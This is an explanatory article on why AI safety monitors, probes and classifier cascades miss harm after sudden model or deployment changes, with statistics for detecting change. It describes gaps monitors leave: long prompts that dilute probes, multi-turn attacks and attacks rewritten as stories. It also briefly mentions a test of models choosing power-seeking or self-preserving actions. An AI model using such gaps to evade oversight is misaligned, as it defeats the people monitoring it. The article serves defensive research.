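# Why safety monitoring fails when an AI system's capability or deployment changes suddenly

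## What safety monitoring takes for granted

Safety monitoring means watching an AI system for harmful or unintended behaviour. Most of it today concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and Gemini, and agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools such as a web browser or a command line. Developers test a model before they release it, screen users' requests and the model's answers, and keep statistics on its use. All of this relies on measurements taken earlier. When the model, its tools, its users or the surrounding software change abruptly, those measurements may no longer describe the system, and the operator may have no sign of this.

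### Where developers look

Before release, developers run evaluations, in which they give the model an input and grade its output by a rule. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, separates tests of what an agent can do from regression tests, which check that it still does what it used to. An agent should pass nearly all of its regression tests, so a falling score suggests a fault. Developers can also use the same fixed set of tasks to set baselines for speed, cost and error rate.

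An evaluation of an agent measures the model together with its harness. The harness is the software around the model, consisting of the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), tools, memory, caching and default settings. Anthropic treats "harness" and "scaffold" as synonyms, and Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) describes a field that keeps mixing up its terms. This broad definition of a harness is useful for monitoring because a change to any part of the software can change the results.

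Most testing before release also takes place under more controlled conditions than those of real use, and a model can respond differently to the same input on different occasions. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) note both points in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that draws on three workshops and 87 papers.

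Once the system is live, runtime monitors check it. A runtime monitor can be a classifier, a probe, a second model or a rule. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while producing an answer. Since the model computes them anyway, a probe needs almost no extra computation. A second model is given written instructions on what to look for. AI companies, outside organisations and governments already use such monitors, according to *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026).

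*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) notes that checking every interaction with a monitor as capable as the model itself could double the cost. Developers therefore build cascades, in which a cheap screen covers all traffic and passes on only what looks suspicious. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a cascade at Anthropic in which a probe on Claude's activations checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. If the probe scores an exchange as harmless, nothing further checks it. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a chip for running language models, notes that in cascades generally, the stronger classifier processes only the traffic passed on to it. It also reports that OpenAI now monitors all tool-using work by its Astra model in external deployment for misalignment, meaning behavior by the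 model itself that departs from what its developers intend, at significant computing cost.

Usage metrics are aggregate figures, such as how many requests the monitor flags, how often the model refuses, and how many people complain. They usually appear on a dashboard. Rao and colleagues found that the practice of monitoring these metrics was immature. Workshop participants asked whether anyone had established performance baselines, and wanted "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review. They thought operators made too little use of telemetry, the data that software sends back about its own use. One participant warned that pop-up surveys tend to get answers only from unhappy people.

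### How old data set the thresholds

A monitor's score means nothing until somebody decides how high is too high. Kramár and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They chose the threshold τ that minimised a weighted average of errors on validation data, examples that they had kept apart from the training set:

τ* = arg min over τ of [ Σ wᵢ · errorᵢ(τ) ] / [ Σ wᵢ ]

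The weight w is 50 for false flags on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false flags on harmless security questions that resemble attacks. A one-point rise in false flags on an ordinary dataset therefore counts as much as a ten-point rise in missed attacks. This weighting is sensible when real attacks are very rare, but it makes the threshold depend on that rarity. The team then measured misses and false flags separately for short prompts, long prompts, multi-turn conversations and other kinds of input, using test data that deliberately differed from the validation data. This is a good precaution, but it covers only the differences the team anticipated.

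Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic compared classifiers by setting each one's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a large collection of people's exchanges with chatbots, which served as the harmless sample. They then counted how many harmful answers got through on roughly 7,000 exchanges from earlier attempts to break the safeguards. A procedure like this fixes the false-flag rate directly. The catch rate, the share of harmful cases that a monitor flags, is measured afterward, and the figure applies to that particular set of attacks.

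The next step is to establish a baseline. The finished system ran on live traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 and flagged 0.05% of queries. An operator with such a figure can compare the next month's flag rate with it every day, since this only requires counting. Measuring the catch rate is harder because someone has to know which interactions were harmful, and Rao and colleagues report that these labels are often late, expensive or never available.

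### Stationarity, drift and regime shift

Stationarity is the assumption that a process keeps the same statistical properties over time. Imperial College London's *Strict Stationarity* gives two versions. Under the strict version, the joint distribution of any set of observations does not depend on when they are taken. The everyday version requires a constant mean, a constant variance, and a relation between earlier and later observations that depends only on the time between them. Monitoring depends on the catch rate and the false-flag rate staying the same. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) ties this stability to the assumption that future inputs will resemble the calibration data.

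Live traffic is never completely stable, because slang changes and people gradually learn what a system is good for. Gradual change in inputs or behaviour is called drift, and an operator who recalibrates from time to time can keep up with much of it. A regime shift is an abrupt, lasting change in a system's behaviour or use, after which earlier measurements no longer describe it. One bad answer or one unusual afternoon is not enough. In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Xie (2026) frames the operator's question as "Has the system's behavior changed?" rather than whether a given answer is good.

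Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to build a model or monitor and the data it now receives. This difference can develop gradually through drift, appear suddenly in a regime shift, or exist from the first day of deployment if the calibration data were a poor sample of real use.

Some of monitoring's assumptions are harder to express as a distribution. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, concludes that existing techniques largely work well on today's systems but depend on features of those systems that may not last, including reasoning in readable text and a limited ability to game tests.

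### What can change in the numbers

Let x be an interaction as the monitor receives it, and let y be whether it is harmful. Researchers in fraud detection and data streams classify shifts by which part of the joint distribution P(x, y) changes.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but P(y|x), the chance that a given input is harmful, does not. *Credit card fraud detection using machine learning* (2020) gives the example of shoppers whose habits change with the seasons while fraudsters' methods stay the same. In prior probability shift, harm becomes more or less common. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) defines it as a change in P(y) alone, with P(x|y), the distribution of inputs among harmful and among harmless cases, unchanged. Concept shift, in the sense most relevant to monitoring, is a change in P(y|x), so the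 same input becomes more or less likely to be harmful.

The effect on a monitor follows from writing out its catch rate:

catch rate = Σₓ P(flag | x) · P(x | harmful)

A monitor's catch rate depends on its rule, which stays fixed until someone retrains it or moves the threshold, and on the make-up of harmful traffic. If harmful requests become more common but are otherwise the same, the catch rate holds and the number of misses grows in proportion. Covariate shift, in which the inputs change but what counts as harmful does not, has less predictable effects. For example, harmful requests that used to arrive as short questions may now appear in the middle of long documents, where the monitor may be less accurate. If only the harmless traffic changes, the false-flag rate changes but the catch rate does not.

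Concept shift does the most damage to old data because it makes the labels wrong. A request to list the passwords on a computer is harmless when sent to a chatbot with no access to one, but it is the first step of a theft when sent to an agent with a command line. A change of policy also makes labels wrong, even if the traffic stays the same. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) gives two reasons why safety classifiers often fail: traffic changes, and the classifier applies the policy it learned in training when the company deploying it wants a different one.

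### What sets off an abrupt change

A more capable model is the most obvious cause of monitoring failure. It can answer questions that its predecessor got wrong, so requests that used to fail become dangerous. A new model can also make an existing probe unreliable, because a probe is trained on one model's activations, and the same positions in another model's activations may not carry the same information. Anthropic's probe for Sonnet 4.5 uses that model's activations, so a successor needs its own probe, or at least proof that the old one still works.

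New tools or settings let an unchanged model do more, such as search the web, run code or work for hours without a person's approval. They are strictly part of the harness, but they deserve separate attention because they add actions that earlier tests never covered. Other harness changes, such as a rewritten system prompt or a cache that drops part of a conversation, alter behaviour without adding any ability. Companies that buy AI from a vendor have little control over when new tools and settings arrive. In the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe, participants said it was hard to adapt to rapid vendor releases and to make sure they could monitor new features before adopting them.

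The users can change while the product stays the same. One participant said that whether the people typing are children or doctors "changes the stakes". Xie adds that change can also begin in the retrieval system, which fetches documents for the model to use, or in the policy that governs refusals.

One of these causes can produce several of the statistical changes at once. When a chatbot gains a browser, people bring it different tasks, which changes the inputs. Misuse may also become more worthwhile, which would change how often harm occurs, and familiar words lead to new actions, which changes what the signal means.

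### A dashboard that shows nothing

Take a service with a million interactions a week, of which 100 are harmful. Its monitor catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The weekly count of flags is

0.95 × 100 + 0.01 × 999,900 = 95 + 9,999 = 10,094

and 5 harmful interactions get through. Then an update lowers the catch rate to 60% and leaves everything else alone. The count becomes 60 + 9,999 = 10,059, a fall of 35. Random variation in the false flags has a standard deviation of √(999,900 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 100, even if nothing at all has changed. (Real traffic comes in clusters and would vary more.) The dashboard looks as it did the week before, while missed harms have gone from 5 to 40.

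Other changes to the same service leave quite different traces:

| What changes | Weekly flags | Change in flags | Missed harms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 10,094 | – | 5 |
| Catch rate falls from 95% to 60% | 10,059 | −35 | 40 |
| Harmful interactions double to 200 | 10,188 | +94 | 10 |
| False-flag rate rises from 1% to 1.2% | 12,094 | +2,000 | 5 |

Only the last row would draw anyone's attention, and no extra harm got through that week. The total number of flags mostly measures harmless traffic, since fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct.

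There are better ways to check the monitor, but they have limits. Staff who read every flag would find 60 real cases instead of the previous 95, a bigger drop than chance would plausibly explain. But they would find about the same number if the monitor were working as well as before and harmful interactions had fallen from 100 to 63. To distinguish these explanations, they would have to search the traffic that the monitor let through, where the 40 misses lie among some 990,000 interactions, or about one in 25,000. A random sample of 10,000 would contain, on average, less than half a case. Running a stored set of known attacks through the monitor gives a catch rate within an hour, but only for attacks like those in the set. If the update made a new kind of attack possible, the monitor might still catch 95% of the stored attacks even if it missed the new ones.

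So it is useful to ask which shifts each instrument in a monitoring scheme can detect, and how soon. Change-point detection, the branch of statistics for determining whether and when the distribution of a data stream changed, provides ways to quantify the delay.

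## How quickly statistics can detect a change

Change-point detection comes from factory quality control. In Walter Shewhart's scheme, the earliest, an inspector plots each measurement and raises an alarm when one falls outside fixed limits. This works well for large faults, but a small fault can go undetected for a long time because the inspector judges each measurement separately. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed adding up the evidence from successive measurements instead.

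*Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) plots 500 random values with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, followed by values with a mean of 0.1 and the same spread. The change is impossible to see in the plot, but a method closely related to Page's detects it roughly 500 values after it happens.

### Page's cumulative sum

Page's method uses two probability distributions, f₀ for the data before the change and f₁ for the data after it. Each new observation x has a log-likelihood ratio, log[f₁(x)/f₀(x)], which is positive if x is more probable after the change than before it. The method keeps a running total W of these ratios and resets it to zero whenever it would become negative:

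W_new = max(0, W_old + log[f₁(x)/f₀(x)])

It raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold h.

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of a system's outputs is harmful and the operator wants to detect a rise to 3 in 1,000. A harmful output is three times as probable after the change, so it adds log 3, or about 1.10, to the total. (All logarithms here are natural.) A harmless output subtracts about 0.002, so about 550 of them cancel one harmful output. At the old rate, 999 harmless outputs occur for each harmful one, so the total keeps falling back to zero, but at the new rate only about 332 do, so the total climbs.

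Without the reset, a year of good behaviour would push the total far below zero, and a new problem would take longer to detect because the total would first have to climb back to zero.

### Fewer false alarms, longer delays

A detector's threshold affects both the false-alarm interval and the detection delay. The false-alarm interval is the average number of observations before an alarm when nothing has changed. The detection delay is the number of observations between a change and the alarm. Lowering the threshold shortens both, so an operator who wants faster detection has to accept more false alarms.

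Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, turned this into a precise problem. Among all procedures with a false-alarm interval of at least γ, which has the shortest average delay in the worst case, when the change comes after the least helpful run of earlier data? Lorden showed that Page's procedure approaches the best possible delay as γ grows. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, then proved that it is exactly optimal. For large γ, the delay is roughly

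detection delay ≈ log γ / D(f₁‖f₀)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log-likelihood ratio of an observation after the change:

D(f₁‖f₀) = Σₓ f₁(x) · log[f₁(x)/f₀(x)]

D is the average amount of evidence each new observation adds, so the total takes about (log γ)/D observations to reach log γ. A threshold of log γ is enough to guarantee the required false-alarm interval, according to *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025), a review of the field.

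For harmful outputs that rise from 1 to 3 per thousand, with one false alarm allowed per million interactions, the calculation is

D = 0.003 · log(0.003/0.001) + 0.997 · log(0.997/0.999) ≈ 0.0013

delay ≈ log(1,000,000) / 0.0013 ≈ 13.8 / 0.0013 ≈ 10,600 interactions

Those 10,600 interactions include about 32 harmful outputs, compared with 11 at the old rate.

This estimate is cautious, because a threshold of 13.8 would produce a false alarm only about once in 1.6 billion interactions in this example. A threshold of about 6.5 would produce one per million and cut the delay to about 4,500 interactions, including about 14 harmful outputs. Moustakides's result shows that no other procedure with the same false-alarm interval has a shorter worst-case delay on the same data, so reducing the delay further without more false alarms would take more informative data rather than better software.

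The simple formula is still useful for comparing different changes:

| Change in the rate of harm | One false alarm per | Divergence | Delay (interactions) | Harmful outputs during the delay |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 to 10 per thousand | million | 0.014 | 980 | 10 |
| 1 to 3 per thousand | million | 0.0013 | 10,600 | 32 |
| 1 to 2 per thousand | million | 0.00039 | 35,700 | 71 |
| 1 to 3 per million | billion | 0.0000013 | 16 million | 48 |

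Small changes take many interactions to detect, but making false alarms rarer adds surprisingly little delay. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) explains that the interval between false alarms grows exponentially with the alarm threshold, while the detection delay grows only in proportion to it. In the main example, making false alarms ten times rarer adds fewer than 1,800 interactions to the delay.

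The time this takes depends on traffic. A service with a million interactions a week would reach 10,600 in under two hours, but it would also have about one false alarm a week. A hospital department with 1,000 interactions a day would need 11 days.

Whether 32 harmful outputs are acceptable depends on the harm. If a shop's chatbot starts to misstate the refund policy, staff can correct 32 answers and apologise. They can do the same for needless refusals or rude replies. But even one event is too many if an agent deletes customers' databases or a model gives out working instructions for a biological weapon.

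### Where AI systems fall short of the theory

Page's method requires a known baseline, a statistic that moves when the system changes, labels or good substitutes for them, and events that happen more than once. Deployed AI systems often lack at least one of these.

Mei observed in *Sequential Change-Point Detection When Unknown Parameters Are Present in the Pre-Change Distribution* (2006) that most research fixes how often false alarms may occur under a given pre-change distribution. Mei instead fixed the detection delay and made false alarms as rare as possible. In practice, an operator has to estimate the pre-change distribution, and a small error can make false alarms much more frequent. Someone who finds 10 harmful outputs in 10,000 labelled interactions would estimate the rate at 1 per thousand, but the true rate could easily be 1.5 per thousand. In that case, a chart designed for one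 false alarm per million interactions would produce one about every 58,000.

Every significant update also makes the old baseline doubtful, and just after deployment there may be hardly any data for a new one. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital that has just introduced an AI scribe, which drafts clinical notes. According to Xie, a fixed baseline may also be inadequate for groups of agents that learn or drift during use.

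A chart can detect a change quickly only if the change clearly shifts the statistic it tracks. On the service with a million interactions a week, the number of flags barely changed when the monitor's catch rate fell from 95% to 60%. Even a chart designed for exactly this fall, with one false alarm a year, would take about 16 weeks on average to raise the alarm. By then the monitor would have missed more than 600 harmful interactions. A similar chart would detect a rise in the false-flag rate from 1% to 1.2% within a day.

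The 10,600-interaction estimate assumes that someone knows immediately and without error whether each output is harmful. An operator could instead track how often the monitor flags outputs. If the monitor flags 95% of harmful outputs and 1% of harmless ones, the false flags make the change harder to detect, and detection takes about 89,000 interactions, including some 270 harmful outputs. This calculation also assumes that the monitor is still as accurate as before. If the update that tripled the rate of harm also reduced the share of harmful outputs the monitor catches to 32%, the two effects would cancel and the number of flags would stay about the same.

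Human labels avoid this problem, but if reviewers take a week, the service handles another million interactions in the meantime and, at the new rate, produces 3,000 harmful outputs.

Each harmful output adds only 1.10 to the chart's total, so it takes at least 13 harmful outputs to reach a threshold of 13.8 and at least 6 to reach 6.5. An operator can set the chart to raise an alarm at the first event, but this only helps if the first event is survivable. Otherwise, the operator has to watch for a milder and more frequent event, such as an agent attempting an action that its permissions block, and hope that it becomes more common before the severe one happens.

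The standard theory also assumes that observations are independent, but conversations are not. Xie notes that users adapt their prompts to previous answers and that tools feed their results back into the model. One person trying 50 versions of the same attack in an hour could trigger an alarm even though the system had not changed. The statistician T. L. Lai extended the theory to dependent data in 1998. *Change, dependence, and discovery* explains that Page's procedure remains close to optimal for such data under certain regularity conditions, but that the operator needs a model of how each observation depends on earlier ones. Nobody has a model that does this accurately for all chatbot conversations.

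### Betting that something has changed

Some newer tests do not require the operator to specify what the data will look like after a change. The test in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) requires only a tolerated error rate, ε. It works like a bet that the true error rate is higher than ε.

The gambler starts with a wealth of 1. After each decision by the system, the correct answer becomes known and gives a loss z between 0 and 1. The gambler's wealth is then multiplied by

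1 + λ(z − ε)

where λ is the stake, chosen before the outcome. Suppose that ε is 0.1 and the stake is 5. An error multiplies the wealth by 5.5, and a correct decision halves it. At an error rate of exactly 10%, the average factor is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the gambler gains nothing on average. At a higher error rate, a sensible gambler makes money. The test therefore treats wealth as evidence and raises an alarm when it reaches 1/δ, where δ is the tolerated probability of a false alarm. With δ at 0.1, the alarm comes at a wealth of 10.

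Ville's inequality, a result from 1939, guarantees that the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ, as long as the expected loss is at most ε at every step. Page's chart, which has only a false-alarm interval, will eventually raise a false alarm if it runs long enough, whereas this test, with δ = 0.1, has at least a 90% chance of never raising one. The guarantee does not depend on the type of shift, and the observations need not be independent.

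The cost is a longer delay, especially if the system has behaved well for a long time. The gambler's wealth has no equivalent of Page's reset, so early losses can leave little to bet with when the change comes. In a simplified case with a fixed stake, Timans and colleagues estimate a worst-case delay proportional to

(log(1/δ) + T) / (λμ)

where T is the number of observations before the change and μ is the amount by which the error rate then exceeds ε. They could reduce the delay by using only recent observations, but this made misleading runs of data more likely to cause false alarms.

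The betting test was tried on three kinds of data, with ε and δ both set to 0.1. The first experiment gradually mixed pictures of house numbers into a stream of ordinary photographs and monitored how well a classifier separated the two. In the second, a classifier trained on satellite images from 2002 to 2012 had to identify land use in images from 2013 to 2017. The third used about 12,000 recordings from a naval gas turbine as its compressor wore out. In all three, a running average of errors reacted quickly but raised too many false alarms. The betting test took longer, but it was the fastest of the methods that kept to the guarantee.

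These experiments support the claim that the test can handle unknown shifts, including gradual ones. They provide less evidence about detecting rare harms in AI systems, because the researchers had the correct answer after every decision and tolerated one error in ten. A chatbot operator may have few labels and be looking for a few harmful outputs per thousand.

Zhou and colleagues remove the need for labels by testing whether the data themselves have changed. Text and images can change in countless ways, so a monitor built to detect one kind of change may miss the others, while one built to detect every kind is less sensitive to each. They therefore let the gambler decide what to look for as the data come in.

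At each step, the gambler uses past observations to choose a scoring function that should give higher scores after the change. The test scores the next observation and subtracts the average score of a calibration set, a stored sample from before the change. This difference, r, determines the return on the bet. To avoid the problem of wealth lost during a long quiet period, the test starts a new bet with one unit at every step and adds up the wealth of all the bets, M:

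M_new = (1 + M_old) · (1 + λr)

An alarm threshold of M = 1/α gives an average false-alarm interval of at least 1/α observations, so α = 0.001 gives at least 1,000. The proof covers only the limit as the calibration set grows, but in the team's simulations, sets of 30 were enough to control false alarms. The idea of a calibration set comes from a 1996 econometrics paper on structural breaks, the economists' term for sudden changes in the parameters of a statistical relationship.

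The team compared several ways of choosing the scoring function. One trained a classifier to separate earlier observations from later ones using embeddings, which represent a text or image as a list of numbers. Another asked a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to propose yes-or-no questions about the data. For restaurant reviews, the researchers raised the share that mentioned ambience from 52% to 88%. The language model soon proposed questions about ambience, and this method detected the change faster than the others and almost as fast as a monitor given the true direction of the change. A fixed monitor based on sample text about ambience was much slower, even though its designers knew what would change. For photographs of birds, the researchers raised the share with yellow bills from 17% to 64%, and combining the two methods detected the change fastest.

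The most realistic test used drafts from an AI scribe at the University of California, San Francisco, and clinicians' edits to them. The notes came from the rheumatology department in the 60 days before and after a known model update. All the adaptive monitors detected the update faster than the fixed ones. The proposed questions also helped to explain the change by showing that clinicians less often had to restructure notes or remove redundant material after the update. Many rheumatologists agreed that the notes had improved.

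A test of this kind can correctly detect a change that turns out to be good, so people still have to decide whether the difference is harmful. Xie suggests that an alarm could lead to an audit, human review, recalibration, a fallback system or the suspension of a feature. Old calibration guarantees may also need to be suspended and rebuilt. Zhou and colleagues warn that a question proposed by a language model may describe something that changed alongside the real cause.

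The changes in these experiments were also large. By the divergence formula, checking whether a review mentions ambience provides, on average, more than 200 times as much evidence of a change as checking whether an output is harmful when the harm rate rises from 1 to 3 per thousand. An adaptive monitor should be good at detecting that a new model writes differently, but it would have much more trouble detecting an update that leaves the style alone and makes one output in 500 dangerous.

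One way outside researchers track commercial systems is to repeatedly send the same prompts to a model. Because the prompts stay the same, a difference in the answers points to the model or its software rather than to the users. Zhou and colleagues did not study these tests.

### What a clean test proves

Before a new version goes live, there is no live traffic to monitor, so the developer has to rely on tests. Suppose that a model completes 10,000 trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of such a clean result is (1 − p)^10,000. Setting this equal to 5% gives

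(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.0003

If a system completes 10,000 trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. For any large number n of trials without a failure, the bound is about 3/n.

If a test shows only that the failure rate is below 3 in 10,000, a service with a million interactions a week could still have up to 300 failures a week. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure. The bound also assumes that the developer recognises every failure. If the grading method misses half of them, the bound doubles to 6 in 10,000.

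More importantly, the bound applies only if the trials are independent draws from the same distribution as real use. Suppose that 10 of the 10,000 trials were long web browser tasks and none failed. Those ten results show only that the failure rate on such tasks is below about 26%. This hardly matters while such tasks make up 0.1% of traffic, but if a new product feature raises their share to 20%, an overall failure rate of about 5% would be consistent with the same test results. If the test included no browser tasks, it would put no limit on their failure rate.

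Once the model changes, the deployed system is no longer the one that was tested, even if users behave exactly as before. The 10,000 trials measured the old version, and whether their results apply to the new one depends on how similar the two are, which the calculation does not measure.

### Forecasting behaviour too rare to observe

A developer can learn more from a test by measuring how close each trial came to failure. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same query may produce a refusal 999 times and a harmful answer once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the probability that a query produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability. A single trial records only whether the behaviour occurred, but the elicitation probability can show that a query is risky even if it has never produced a harmful answer.

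If a million queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63%. In practice, much of the risk often comes from a few queries that are unusually likely to produce one, and a small test may not include any of them. Jones and colleagues therefore estimate how high the per-query probabilities would be in a larger sample.

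They first convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with the largest values in a sample, suggests that the top of the distribution will often follow a straight line:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

Here S(ψ) is the share of queries with a score above ψ. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test, then extend it. Setting S to 1/100,000, for example, gives the score that one query in 100,000 should exceed.

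The test of the forecasts used 100,000 generated queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Each forecast used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. For efficiency, most of the experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence rather than any useful answer.

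Across these settings, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. For misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, the figure was 86%. The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts were very far off. A simpler method, fitting a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 on the same scale. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line method. An underestimate could lead a developer to release a model that needs more work.

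A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku came closer to real misuse. The researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and looked for a key term from the dangerous instructions. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 0.5. They also tested whether system prompts would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions in multiple-choice questions. In this test, the average error in the predicted highest probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. However, a multiple-choice answer is much easier to measure than an agent's actions over several hours, and the researchers caution that the two may differ.

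The results are good evidence that a small test can reveal risks not directly observed in it. However, the experiments only cover deployments up to about a thousand times the size of the test, while a popular model may receive billions of queries. They do not show whether the trend remains linear at that scale.

The forecasts also assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when this is false. They hope past queries will often represent future ones, and suggest building tests from earlier usage or running a small beta test. But they acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model and that users may try new things as it becomes more capable. A beta test would miss any of these changes that happen after it ends.

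One proposal is to keep measuring elicitation probabilities during deployment and use the highest so far as a warning of how close the model is to an unwanted behaviour. New queries would then improve the forecast as they arrived, which would help with gradual drift. After an abrupt update, however, the old probabilities describe a model that is no longer in use, and the developer has to sample the new one before making another forecast.

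## Experiments that move a monitor away from its training conditions

When a monitor fails in live use, the operator often cannot tell why, because the model, the users and the attacks may all have changed at once. In an experiment, researchers can train a monitor under one condition, change only that condition, and run the same monitor again.

### Longer prompts

Kramár and colleagues trained their cyberattack probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash on 3,175 examples, none of them long. They then built long prompts by combining a request with the code of several software projects. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens (words or parts of words). In the harmful prompts, the request came at the start, at the end or just before the last project.

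One common design, an attention probe, missed 10% of short attacks and 88% of long ones. Adding long prompts to the training data reduced the same design's miss rate on long attacks to 1.3%. The model's activations therefore still contained the evidence of an attack, but the original probe had learned to combine it poorly.

A probe computes a value for every token and has to turn these values into one score. The simplest design averages them. If 100 tokens out of 900,000 are harmful, they make up about 0.01% of the average, and a linear probe of this kind missed 99% of long attacks. An attention probe takes a weighted average instead:

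score = Σ wⱼvⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Here vⱼ is the value of token j and wⱼ is its weight. The probe learns to give relevant tokens larger weights. If each harmful token gets 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary one, 100 harmful tokens account for 99% of the total weight in a 1,000-token prompt but only 10% in a 900,000-token prompt.

The team's MultiMax design uses the highest value instead of an average, so extra text cannot dilute it. But a longer prompt has more tokens that might score high by accident. If this happened to one ordinary token in a million, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens would have a 0.1% chance of a false flag, and one of 900,000 tokens would have a 59% chance. As a compromise, the team selected for further tests a design that takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest of these averages.

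| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear probe, plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe, long training prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 35.5% |
| MultiMax probe | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% | 44.8% |
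| Ten-token windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with instructions | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

Training on long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, because the activations did not fit in the chips' memory. The window design achieved a similar result when trained only on short prompts, as did a design found by AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses a language model to write and improve programs.

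The window probe still did poorly on two other shifts. It missed about a quarter of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation, although the training data included 41 such conversations, and 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. Using Gemini 2.5 Flash itself as the monitor roughly halved both figures. However, language models can also fail, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite missed 55% of long attacks. A cascade that passed about 8% of prompts from the probe to Flash had a lower overall error than either alone, though the uncertainty was large.

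The overall error score could also mislead. It gave heavy weight to false flags on ordinary traffic, and the attention probe scored 3.5% despite missing 88% of long attacks. Flash Lite missed far fewer of them but scored slightly worse, at 3.7%. A developer who looked only at this score would have had little warning that the probe might miss attacks once users started pasting in whole codebases.

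### Changes inside the model

An update to a model can change its activations even if the prompts stay the same. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues simulated such a change by adding noise to embeddings. They used two small Qwen models to turn 10,000 online comments, half of them toxic, into embeddings. They then trained a simple classifier on the original embeddings and tested it on the noisy ones.

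The main measure was ROC-AUC (AUC), the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen toxic comment higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 50%. The classifier's AUC started at about 85%. It changed little with noise at a strength of 0.01, but fell to about 50% at 0.02.

The classifier's confidence, the probability it assigns to the label it chooses, fell much less. The average dropped 14%, from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of the errors had a confidence above 0.8. This happened because this kind of classifier assigns high confidence to any point far from the boundary between its two classes, and noise can move a comment far onto the wrong side.

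Sahoo and colleagues conclude that standard monitoring would not reliably detect such a failure. This is true if the operator only checks whether confidence looks high. But change-point detection would easily pick up a fall of 0.12 in average confidence, because chance would typically move the average by less than 0.01 in a test set of about 2,000 comments. The operator still could not tell from that fall that the classifier had become useless.

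The size of the noise is a bigger problem for the study. The paper equates a strength of 0.02 with a turn of about 1° in the direction of the embedding. But its formula adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of at least 896 dimensions. The typical length of the total change is then

0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.60

The embedding has a length of 1, so the change turns it by about 31°, whereas a total change of length 0.02 would turn it by about 1°. The paper also reports a collapse when the same vector is added to every embedding at the highest strength tested. This is hard to explain, because a shared shift should change all the scores by nearly the same amount and leave their order almost intact.

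Random noise is also a poor imitation of an update because it moves each comment in a different direction and destroys information, whereas an update applies one new set of weights to every input. According to an appendix to the paper, real updates may cause different kinds of drift.

Two later studies used real changes to models. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two open models to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, private information and refusals. Duan then updated the models in 12 ways and tested the old probes on the new activations. Repeating this with different layers and training samples gave 2,520 comparisons.

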